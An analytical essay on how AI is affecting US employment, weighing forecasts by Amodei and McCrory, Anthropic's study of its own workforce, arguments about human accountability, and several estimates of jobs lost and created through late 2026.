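Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, where McCrory works, has made some of the best-known predictions of the opposite outcome. In May 2025, he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Such a substitute could also do the new tasks that workers moved into, which would weaken the reinstatement effect.

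Amodei sounded more hopeful in May. According to Fortune (2026), he cited both the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that a system's slowest part limits its overall speed. He suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill everyone's time and make each person ten times as productive. Employment would then hold steady only if customers bought ten times as much. If labor is the only cost and the price falls by 90%, an elasticity of 1 is enough. If labor is 60% of the cost, the price falls by only 54% and the elasticity must be about 3. The required elasticity was only 1.8 when AI saved 30% of the labor, so at that labor share demand must respond more strongly to price as AI automates more of the job.

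Another difficulty is that markets and workers need time to adjust before cheaper production leads to new jobs, and Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

Amodei dropped the softer tone in a June essay, writing that "significant enduring job loss" might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted to give governments and companies the best chance to prepare (Fortune, 2026). He proposed better data on displacement, incentives to slow or reduce it, and a universal basic income if the demand for labor fell more permanently. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise suggests encouraging companies to manage displacement gradually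 if AI becomes a general substitute for labor.

On December 7, 2026, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported his latest remarks, in which he said that risks to employment may constrain how quickly the United States deploys AI. 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026) reported the slightly stronger claim that deployment may need to slow because of those risks. Both reported that he opposed a unilateral pause by the US industry.

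Amodei and McCrory could both be right. McCrory's forecast runs only to July 2027, while the period Amodei gave in 2025 lasts until May 2030. Low unemployment next summer would confirm McCrory's forecast, but Amodei's could still come true in the almost three years that followed.

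## Whether human accountability gains value, and for how many people

McCrory expects people to keep the tasks that AI cannot yet do well. The accountability argument also applies to tasks that AI does perfectly well, because a person may still have to answer for the result. Even if AI prepared flawless accounts, investors would still want a person they could hold responsible for the figures.

### Accountability, expertise, judgment and oversight

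People often use "accountability" loosely to cover expertise, judgment, and oversight as well. A business preparing a tax return needs all four. The accountant who fills in the return needs expertise, which the labor economist David Autor (2024) defines in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* as the knowledge or competency a particular task requires. Deciding how to treat a payment that the rules don't clearly cover takes judgment. A manager provides oversight by checking and correcting the draft. The partner who signs the return is accountable. If it is wrong, the client can sue, the licensing board can withdraw the partner's license, and the firm can dismiss the partner.

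AI can already supply some of the expertise, judgment and oversight, but it can't be accountable in the partner's sense, because it has no money to pay damages, no license to lose and no career to protect.

Jill Yahnite (2026), in *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, argues that companies need a named human owner for every consequential AI project. Yahnite, who sells sales-leadership services, describes the head of a $2 million company who came to a meeting with a chatbot's recommendation for a service that finds potential customers, but the service didn't suit the company's budget or needs. This was a failure of judgment, which a chatbot that knew the budget might have avoided. The company would still need someone to answer for the purchase, so the case for human accountability can hold even if AI improves enough to defeat the case for human judgment.

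Some of the demand for an accountable person comes from the law. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every filing made for a client. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and a judge can impose sanctions if they didn't. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief that cites invented cases is therefore accountable for them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its annual and quarterly reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Licensing boards, insurers and customers can have similar requirements.

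Neither law requires many people. A public company needs two officers to certify its reports whether it employs 500 people or 500,000, and one lawyer can sign a brief that once took five associates to research. A business can also be accountable in its own right. If a software company guarantees its automated tax returns and insures itself against mistakes, customers can sue the company even though no employee has looked at their returns.

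### Why accountability might command a higher price

Suppose a contract costs $1,000 to draft and another $200 for a lawyer to check and sign. AI then cuts the drafting cost to $10. Clients who wouldn't have paid $1,200 may pay $210, so lawyers have more contracts to sign. If the number of lawyers whom clients trust doesn't grow as quickly, those lawyers can charge more than $200 to check and sign a contract.

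This works only if clients need the signature and few people can provide it. Autor makes the same point about expertise, which earns a premium when it is necessary and relatively scarce. He compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both make quick decisions to prevent fatal collisions, and people could blame either for a death. In 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, a difference Autor attributes to the years of training a controller needs. Accountability evidently pays well only when few people are competent to take it on.

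McCrory expects oversight to gain value too. His reason, given in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, is that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it. Axios adds that the need for humans could be a bottleneck that slows the gains from AI or a "force multiplier" that keeps everyone employed.

### From the price of review to the number of jobs

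A higher price for each reviewer's time does not settle how many reviewers a company needs. Imagine ten people who write 100 reports a week and spend 20% of their time reviewing them, which is the equivalent of two full-time reviewers. AI takes over everything except the review, and each report takes as long to review as before. If customers still want 100 reports, two people are enough. If they want 300, the company needs six. It needs all ten only if output grows fivefold, to 500. In general:

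people needed = original staff × share of time spent on review × growth in output

| Share of time spent on review | People needed if output stays the same | People needed if output triples | Growth in output that keeps all ten jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3 | tenfold |
| 20% | 2 | 6 | fivefold |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | twofold |

In this example, accountability can gain value while jobs disappear. Suppose the original ten people earned $80,000 each, and the six who remain after output triples earn $120,000 each. Their pay rose by half, but four people lost their jobs, and the company's total wages fell from $800,000 to $720,000.

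Whether output grows fivefold depends on how much more customers buy at the lower price. By the same arithmetic as in Amodei's example, and with pay unchanged, keeping all ten people requires a price elasticity of demand of 1 if labor is the only cost, and about 2.5 if labor is 60% of costs.

The time needed to review each report could also change. If AI makes subtle mistakes that double the review time, 300 reports would need 12 reviewers, more people than the company started with. If AI does half the checking, the reports would need only three.

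### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose employees already direct more work than they could read. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists the evidence that study used: personnel records, calendars, Slack messages, logs of AI agents' activity, hiring managers' scorecards and conversations with 17 employees. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little further instruction.

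By August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. As Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains, this ratio compares the agents' running time, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes, with a 40-hour week for each employee. An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, so the ratio doesn't measure the agents' share of the company's work.

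The study found that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites the weekly figures by department. At 250 words a minute, a person in marketing and communications would need 12 hours, one in legal and policy 26, and one in finance and accounting 43. In engineering and research, a person would need 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

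If accountability required someone to read every line, each engineer would need more than ten full-time readers, and AI would create a great many jobs. Anthropic has not hired those readers. Its employees have instead turned to what the study calls "meta-work": building tools to monitor agents, writing instructions for groups of them, and having one agent sort requests from the others or review their output. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in those sessions waiting for a person.

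These findings support the claim that human attention becomes scarce when machine output is cheap. Hiring managers at Anthropic have also started to value autonomy and judgment more, and technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan less. A company that wants people to answer for agents' work would look for similar qualities, though valuing them isn't quite the same as valuing accountability.

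The gain has gone mostly to experienced people. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff after early 2025. Token Runner quotes an April 2026 survey from the study in which around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

However, a group's share of staff can fall while its number rises. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while the technical share of its staff fell from 61% to 56%. Suppose it had grown from 1,000 employees to 3,000. Technical staff would have risen from 610 to 1,680, and junior technical staff from about 128 to 235. This calculation is rough because the percentages don't cover exactly the same periods, but Anthropic probably employs more junior technical staff than it used to. The number of junior technical hires may also have held steady,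 since a fall in their share from 27% to 9% would leave the number unchanged if total hiring tripled.

Anthropic's growth is the main reason to be careful about applying the study to other employers. Its business has expanded so quickly that it could automate a great deal, still hire, and find new work for people whose tasks disappeared. One team that wrote short text for the company's website began using AI for it in the spring, then moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. An insurer with flat sales might have nowhere to move such a team. Anthropic can also attract experienced engineers more easily than most companies, so it loses less if it stops hiring beginners.

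The study shows how far a company can separate accountability for work from reading it, and how quickly its hiring can change, but it can't show how many people other companies will need. Outside researchers have also questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article published shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. A company that sells AI agents benefits when investors hear how much work the agents do. It has less to gain from publicizing a fall in junior hiring, so that finding is harder to dismiss as advertising.

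### Blame without control

The person who answers for a piece of work may have little power over it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a technological system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident "primarily on human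 error". The operators had made the accident worse, but they were relying on misleading instruments, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

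Office workers who supervise AI could end up in a similar position. Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic* quotes an engineer at Anthropic who imagined "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes". An engineer can closely examine the work of one Claude, but being accountable for 100 may mean little more than agreeing to take the blame. An employer that only wants someone to blame has no reason to pay for much expertise and can use one person for a great many machines, so these jobs would be few and unattractive.

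Defenders of the optimistic reading can answer that accountability need not work this way. A regulator could limit how much work one person may sign for, or require that the signer have time to examine it and authority to stop the system. Experienced professionals might also refuse to risk their licenses on work they haven't checked. Such limits would keep more people employed but make the service more expensive. Employers and legislators would have to choose them, since the need for a signature doesn't automatically create them.

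### When AI does the checking

Companies can also automate the review. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. Most still checked its output, especially where mistakes would be serious. A year later, some employees had agents checking other agents.

The quality of the agents' code may make this easier to justify. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the October study, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code, and the company deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. The researchers caution that engineers did not adopt agents at random and that more code isn't necessarily better. Deletion rates could also be low because nobody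 has checked the code closely enough to find its faults.

In the example of the ten report writers, suppose AI takes over three-quarters of the checking, so that the human share falls from 20% of the original work to 5%. Tripling output would then require only one and a half people, and the company would need to produce 20 times as many reports as it originally did to keep all ten. The people who remain would still be accountable and might be very well paid.

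The strongest argument for keeping human reviewers is that AI reviewers may miss the same errors that AI writers make. One security engineer in Anthropic's 2025 study said that a solution from Claude was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might propose. It took an experienced person to see the problem. Where such a mistake could be disastrous, an insurer or a client may keep requiring human review long after AI becomes the better reviewer on average. That would protect some reviewers' jobs, but it gives employers little reason to keep people checking routine work.

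### Training the people who will answer for the work

The security engineer could recognize the danger because of earlier experience, and Gogia warned that beginners would miss that experience if AI took over their tasks. Payroll data already suggest a wider problem. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

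One of the 58 companies that Anthropic studied in November decided it could manage without junior analysts, because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing those queries and defending them. Even juniors who get hired may learn less from their colleagues. In the 2025 study, one Anthropic employee said junior people came with questions less often than before.

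Anthropic offers its employees equity, tracks which jobs are at risk and moves people into new roles. It admits in its October report, as quoted by Token Runner, that of these measures "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

A shortage of experienced people would make human accountability more valuable, though few optimists have this reason in mind. Suppose 100 senior members of a profession retire each year, and half of all juniors stay long enough to replace them. The profession has to hire 200 juniors a year to keep its numbers steady. If it hires only 80, it will eventually gain 40 new seniors for every 100 who retire. Those who remain will be able to charge more, so accountability would gain value even as the number of jobs fell.

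Autor suggests a more hopeful possibility, that AI could enable people with less training to do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly paid experts. He cites an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which access to ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and improved quality most among the weakest writers. In another study, AI-suggested replies helped new customer service agents reach the level of experienced ones in three months instead of ten. If AI speeds up learning this way, a profession could train its next generation with fewer years of routine work.

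Autor's example of how expert work can spread, the nurse practitioner, predates the current wave of AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree, which qualifies them to diagnose patients and prescribe medication, tasks once reserved for doctors. In the United States, their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Better training and electronic records helped, but Autor gives most of the credit to institutions. Supporters had to create courses and a certification system, then win changes to the rules on who may practice medicine, against fierce opposition from the American Medical Association.

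That history suggests that AI could help many more people become accountable for expert work, if the law lets them. But it would do so by making their expertise less scarce, and scarcity was supposed to raise its price. Pay and employment can both rise only if demand grows fast enough, as it has for nurse practitioners. Autor expects demand for healthcare, education and software to keep growing as their costs fall, but he accepts that rapid productivity growth will reduce employment in other fields.

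He also says his case is about what is attainable and is not a forecast. AI would help people who already have some foundation, such as a nurse learning an unfamiliar procedure, but could be dangerous when used by someone with none. The experiments he cites measured how well novices worked once they had a job. An employer who sees AI bring a novice up to an experienced worker's level in three months might hire more novices, or might give the AI to the experienced workers and hire nobody.

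## Jobs lost and created so far

Researchers have counted some of the jobs that employers cut or created because of AI in the four years between ChatGPT's release and late 2026. Nobody has produced a complete count, partly because some of the losses leave no record.

### What a net count needs

AI can remove jobs by leading employers to end existing ones or by leading them not to open new ones. It can add jobs when companies spend money on building AI, and when it makes something cheaper and customers buy enough extra to keep more people busy. In simplified form:

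net effect = jobs from AI spending + jobs from cheaper output − jobs ended − jobs never opened

| Part of the count | What researchers can observe |
|---|---|
| Jobs from AI spending | Growth at AI companies, builders and equipment makers |
| Jobs from cheaper output | Growth in occupations that use AI heavily |
| Jobs ended | Layoffs, when the employer gives AI as the reason |
| Jobs never opened | Slower hiring, which often has other causes |

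Estimating how many jobs AI has eliminated or created requires a comparison with an economy without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose a country has 1,000 jobs this year and 1,020 next year, but would have had 1,030 next year without AI. AI's net effect is then a loss of 10 jobs, even though employment grew by 20.

Workers also move between employers. When an electrician leaves a housing site for a data center, the housing site has a vacancy. The country gains a job only if someone who would otherwise be out of work fills that vacancy.

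The largest source of job losses may be the hardest to count. Human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to SIEPR.

### The Economist's estimate of a million jobs

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (September 2026) is the most direct attempt at a US total. The magazine estimated that AI had created around one million American jobs, against roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023. The difference of 800,000 jobs is about 0.5% of the 163.6 million people the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as employed in November in *The Employment Situation* (2026).

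The Economist did not publish the sum behind its million, but two of its figures come close to that total.

| Group | Jobs above trend | Trend used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Five industries central to building data centers, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing | 320,000 since 2023 | Construction and manufacturing in general |
| Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists | 730,000 since 2022 | Professional employment in general |
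| Total | 1,050,000 | |

Other estimates in the article are about as large. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, used career histories to identify jobs that would not exist without AI and found about a million, or 1% of professional jobs. LinkedIn estimates that employers created 640,000 AI-specific jobs and nearly half a million data-center jobs between 2023 and 2025. These figures support the rough size of the estimate, but they are not fully independent, because Levanon's career histories also come mostly from LinkedIn.

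The Economist accepts that AI did not create every job above trend. Upgrades to the electricity grid and other factory building also employ electricians, for example. If AI accounted for only half of the 1.05 million, it would still have created 525,000 jobs, more than twice the number of layoffs.

AI may also have changed the trend that software jobs are compared against. Suppose employment in every profession would have grown by 8% without AI. With AI, software jobs grow by 10% and other professional jobs by only 5%. Software growth is then 5 points higher than growth in the other professions, but AI added only 2 of those points. The other 3 come from slower growth in the other professions, which the method wrongly counts as jobs AI created in software.

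The method also counts losses more narrowly than gains. Any growth above trend can count as a gain, whatever caused it, while the 200,000 losses include only layoffs that someone has attributed to AI. The employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 16,000 announced AI-related job cuts a month in 2026, less than 1% of the 1.7 million workers US employers let go in a typical month.

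The 200,000 therefore leaves out hires that employers never made. The Economist wrote that the million jobs created "appears more than enough" to offset weaker hiring in many back-office roles, but it gave no figure for that weaker hiring. Some of its evidence suggests the number may be large. Since January 2023, employment has fallen by about 10% among customer service workers and by roughly 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. Secretarial work was shrinking long before ChatGPT, so AI can't account for all of that decline. But if The Economist had measured shrinking occupations against a trend, as it did growing ones, the losses would probably be well above 200,000, though they would have to reach a million to cancel the gains.

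### How long the building jobs will last

About 30% of the 1.05 million jobs are in the industries building and equipping data centers. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, earlier counted about 119,900 jobs that AI directly created in 2024, more than 110,000 of them in construction. Building a large data center takes roughly 1,500 on-site workers and up to three years.

Construction jobs depend on how much companies are building, not on how many buildings already exist. Suppose 100 data centers are under construction, each with 1,500 workers for three years. Builders then employ 150,000 people and must start about 33 new sites a year to keep that number steady. If companies start only 17 a year, employment falls by about half within three years, even though the country has more data centers than ever.

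There was little sign of such a fall in September, when spending on data-center construction was running at more than $75 billion a year, nearly 60% higher than a year earlier. Some related jobs may also outlast the construction. Technicians have to maintain the machines, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects utilities to be the fastest-growing large sector between now and 2035.

Employers are struggling to find these workers. Average hourly earnings rose by more than 13% in electrical-equipment manufacturing in the year to June. When an economist from the industry's trade association asked the head of a transformer factory what help she needed most, she asked whether he could run a production line. These shortages show that demand is real, but they also suggest that some of the new workers left other jobs, which employers then struggle to fill.

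### Other evidence on the balance

Economists at Goldman Sachs came to the opposite conclusion. They found that jobs were disappearing in occupations where AI is likely to replace workers and increasing in those where it is more likely to assist them. Overall, they estimated that AI had reduced monthly job growth by about 16,000 over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Over 12 months, that adds up to 192,000 fewer jobs, or about 0.1% of US employment. The Economist's estimate covers a longer period and uses a different method, so both could be roughly right. But because the two estimates differ on whether AI has added or removed jobs overall, a ratio of five jobs created for each one lost looks far too precise.

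Some evidence suggests that cheaper output also creates jobs. Between 2023 and 2025, employment rose by about 11% among paralegals and 6% among market-research analysts, compared with around 2.5% nationally. Both occupations involve a lot of reading and summarizing, which AI does well. Rising demand for cheaper legal work and research would explain the growth, though The Economist did not rule out other causes.

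Noahpinion also cites a Census Bureau survey in which most companies reported that AI had not changed their total employment. Among the rest, more reported an increase than a decrease. Of the companies using AI, 10% said it had performed a task that an employee used to do, and 11% said it had introduced a task nobody had been doing. Noahpinion also cites a study by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, who found that companies adopting more AI tended to hire more people, including for entry-level jobs. But a growing company has more money to spend on AI, so its growth may explain the adoption rather than the reverse. And if a company grows by taking customers from a competitor, its hiring record doesn't show the jobs the competitor lost.

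### Workers' own reports

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist who calls himself an AI pessimist, had YouGov survey 1,250 employed US adults between July 30 and August 4, 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, about 6% said they had landed a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement that they believed was related to AI. Dixon described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026).

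Twice as many people in the sample reported gaining a job as losing one. But everyone in the sample had a job when they answered, so the survey missed people who had lost a job to AI and were still looking for work. If 100 people lost their jobs to AI and 60 of them found new ones, a survey of employed people could reach only those 60.

This omission probably isn't large enough to reverse the result by itself. If 3% of employed Americans had lost a job to AI and 6% held jobs created by AI, that would be about 4.9 million people and 9.8 million people, respectively. For losses to match gains, another 4.9 million people would have to be out of work because of AI. Only 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026, so AI would have to have caused about 70% of unemployment, unless many of the people it displaced had stopped looking for work.

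A bigger problem is that the percentages imply implausibly large totals. The 4.9 million losses are nearly 25 times The Economist's estimate of layoffs, and the 9.8 million new jobs are almost ten times its estimate of jobs created. Small errors matter when few people answer yes. In a sample of 1,250, 3% is about 38 people. If one respondent in 50 misunderstood the question or wrongly blamed AI for a layoff, that would account for 25 of them. Dixon acknowledges that workers can't easily know whether AI caused a change in their job.

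The questions also don't measure net job creation. A promotion may leave the number of jobs unchanged, and a person who takes a new AI role has usually left another job or turned one down. Even if Dixon had surveyed people without jobs, the answers would not show hires that employers never made, because a graduate who has never found work has not lost a job.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

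Comparing occupations avoids relying on workers or employers to say what AI has done. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which introduced observed exposure, used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. It compared workers in the most exposed quarter with the 30% who had zero exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release. Unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

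They also varied the cutoff for high exposure from the median to the top 5%, and repeated the analysis with unemployment insurance claims. Neither check showed a clear effect.

The study would have detected mass layoffs. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce had been laid off, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would have risen from 3% to 43%. The study should also have detected a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, in which that group's unemployment doubled from 3% to 6%. But Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that it could not detect a difference smaller than about 1 percentage point. A quarter of the US labor force is about 43 million people, so more than 400,000 of them, twice the number of layoffs in The Economist's estimate, could have become unemployed without producing a clear result.

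An occupation's unemployment rate can also miss people who have never had a job. The survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so a new graduate who can't get hired as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. In occupations with no exposure, the rate stayed at about 2% a month. In highly exposed occupations, it fell by about half a percentage point, and the average decline from 2022 since ChatGPT's release was 14%. The decline was barely statistically significant, and older workers had no such decline. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

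The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, studied the mix of jobs across the whole economy with the Brookings Institution. It found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release, as NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reported. The researchers also found that people from exposed jobs did not make up a growing share of the unemployed, as they should have if AI were pushing them out of work. A Yale analysis on October 14, 2026, still found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Stable shares are good evidence against a sudden collapse in office work, but they would not reveal a company that replaced two junior analysts with two senior ones, because the number of analysts would be the same.

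### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of harm concerns the replacement of junior workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and follow employment in each group by age. In August 2026, they updated the study with data through June.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The 16% in the earlier version was calculated differently, adjusting for changes that affected each company as a whole. By the new measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. More experienced workers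 had no comparable gap.

A relative fall of 19% does not mean that 19% of young workers' jobs disappeared. If two occupations each employ 100 young people and ten of them move from the exposed occupation to the other, employment becomes 90 in one and 110 in the other. The gap is 18%, but nobody is out of work. In the ADP data, for every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47, so total employment in the age group had fallen by about 2%.

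The number of lost opportunities depends on what would have happened without AI. If young people's employment had grown by 10% in every occupation, there would have been 110 jobs for every 100 original workers instead of 98, a shortfall of 12. If some of the growth in less exposed occupations came from young people who couldn't find work in exposed ones, the true shortfall is smaller.

Employers never opened most of the missing jobs. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell at least as much in occupations exposed to AI as in less exposed ones, but hiring slowed more in the exposed occupations. The Economist's layoff figure leaves out these losses.

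### Disputes over AI's role

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline they found. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. It had risen by about 13 points during the pandemic, when office workers could stay at home, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had erased the pandemic rise by late 2022 but continued for another three and a half years, which is hard to attribute to the pandemic boom alone.

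Interest rates also rose around the time ChatGPT arrived, and higher rates can make companies hire less. When the researchers accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations stayed at about 18 points. Remote work is another possible cause, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler, who used online career profiles and job postings, found that adjusting for remote work greatly weakened the link with AI. In the ADP data, the adjustment reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15.

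Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation made the most difference, halving the gap to 9 points and leaving it only weakly significant. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is especially strong in the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The researchers treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range.

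Some details point to AI as a cause. The declines were greatest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell most in states where people use Claude the most. High interest rates don't easily explain either pattern, although the states that use Claude heavily may also differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

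The most serious doubt is whether the gap is as large in the country as it is in ADP's records, which overrepresent large companies. The researchers compared their data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. This table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations among the youngest workers:

| Industries | ADP records | Government survey |
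|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The sources agree closely on white-collar industries and disagree on schools, hospitals and government. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The 2.2-point gap across all industries is also small enough to be due to chance, and young people whom large companies didn't hire may have found work at smaller ones.

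A shortfall of 12 jobs for every 100 young workers would be enough to cancel The Economist's net gain of 800,000 jobs. The United States has more than 7 million workers of that age, and among 7 million the shortfall would be 840,000 jobs. If the national effect is only a sixth as large, as the government survey suggests, most of the gain remains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the whole economy, so the larger shortfall is better seen as an upper estimate.

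Other research on early careers is also mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found employment gains in more exposed sectors through 2024. It also cites Tucker, who found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trend may have begun earlier. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper from September, tracks new college graduates by their major's exposure to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

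Fortune (2026), however, reported that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 fell to 5.6% in March 2026 after reaching 9.2% in September 2025. Both findings can be true if graduates who would once have become junior analysts are instead working in shops or restaurants, in worse jobs than they had trained for.

### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

Employers can also respond to AI by paying less. Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, growth in inflation-adjusted wages declined by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. Apollo concludes that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. It estimates that this affects 5.8 million workers.

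Apollo is an investment firm, so it has an interest in whether AI raises profits and in how the public views AI's effects. Its results are also hard to reconcile with other research. Service workers had a 24.3% decline and the lowest-paid quarter had a 10.7% decline, while top earners had no significant decline. Yet Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mainly by changing how many young people they employed, with little difference in base pay. Their data exclude bonuses, overtime and stock, so they could have missed some pay cuts.

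### Software and customer service

Programmers and customer service representatives have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, but their employment has moved in opposite directions. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal article that reported record-high software employment in February 2026. Noahpinion reported in September that software developers' share of total employment was still rising. According to LinkedIn figures in The Economist, employers now advertise about twice as many jobs for AI engineers and AI executives as they did in 2023–24, though some of the ads for AI engineers may have replaced ads for other developers.

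The growth has not reached beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found falling employment among the youngest workers in some occupations, including software development. Software development can therefore support an optimistic or a pessimistic view, depending on whether one looks at total employment or at new graduates.

Total employment in customer service has fallen by about 10% in the United States since January 2023. The decline might be due to AI, since much of the work consists of routine tasks that AI agents do increasingly well. But companies can also move this work abroad, and US figures alone don't separate jobs lost to software from jobs moved to other countries.

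### The national figures in December 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, published on December 4. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, but the number of employed people also fell, by 123,000, so there was no net move into jobs. The labor force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million.

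If the share of adults in the labor force had stayed at its November 2025 level, with the same number of people employed, unemployment would have been about 5.1%. People also leave the workforce to retire, study or care for relatives, and the share of adults in it had hardly changed since January, so this doesn't show that AI drove a million people out. Only 328,000 people were officially "discouraged", meaning they wanted a job but had stopped looking because they believed there were none for them.

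Analysts disagreed about what the report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). He argued that employers could not add many jobs because almost everyone who wanted a job already had one. There is some reason to doubt this, because hourly wages had risen by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and employers competing hard for scarce workers would normally have to raise pay faster.

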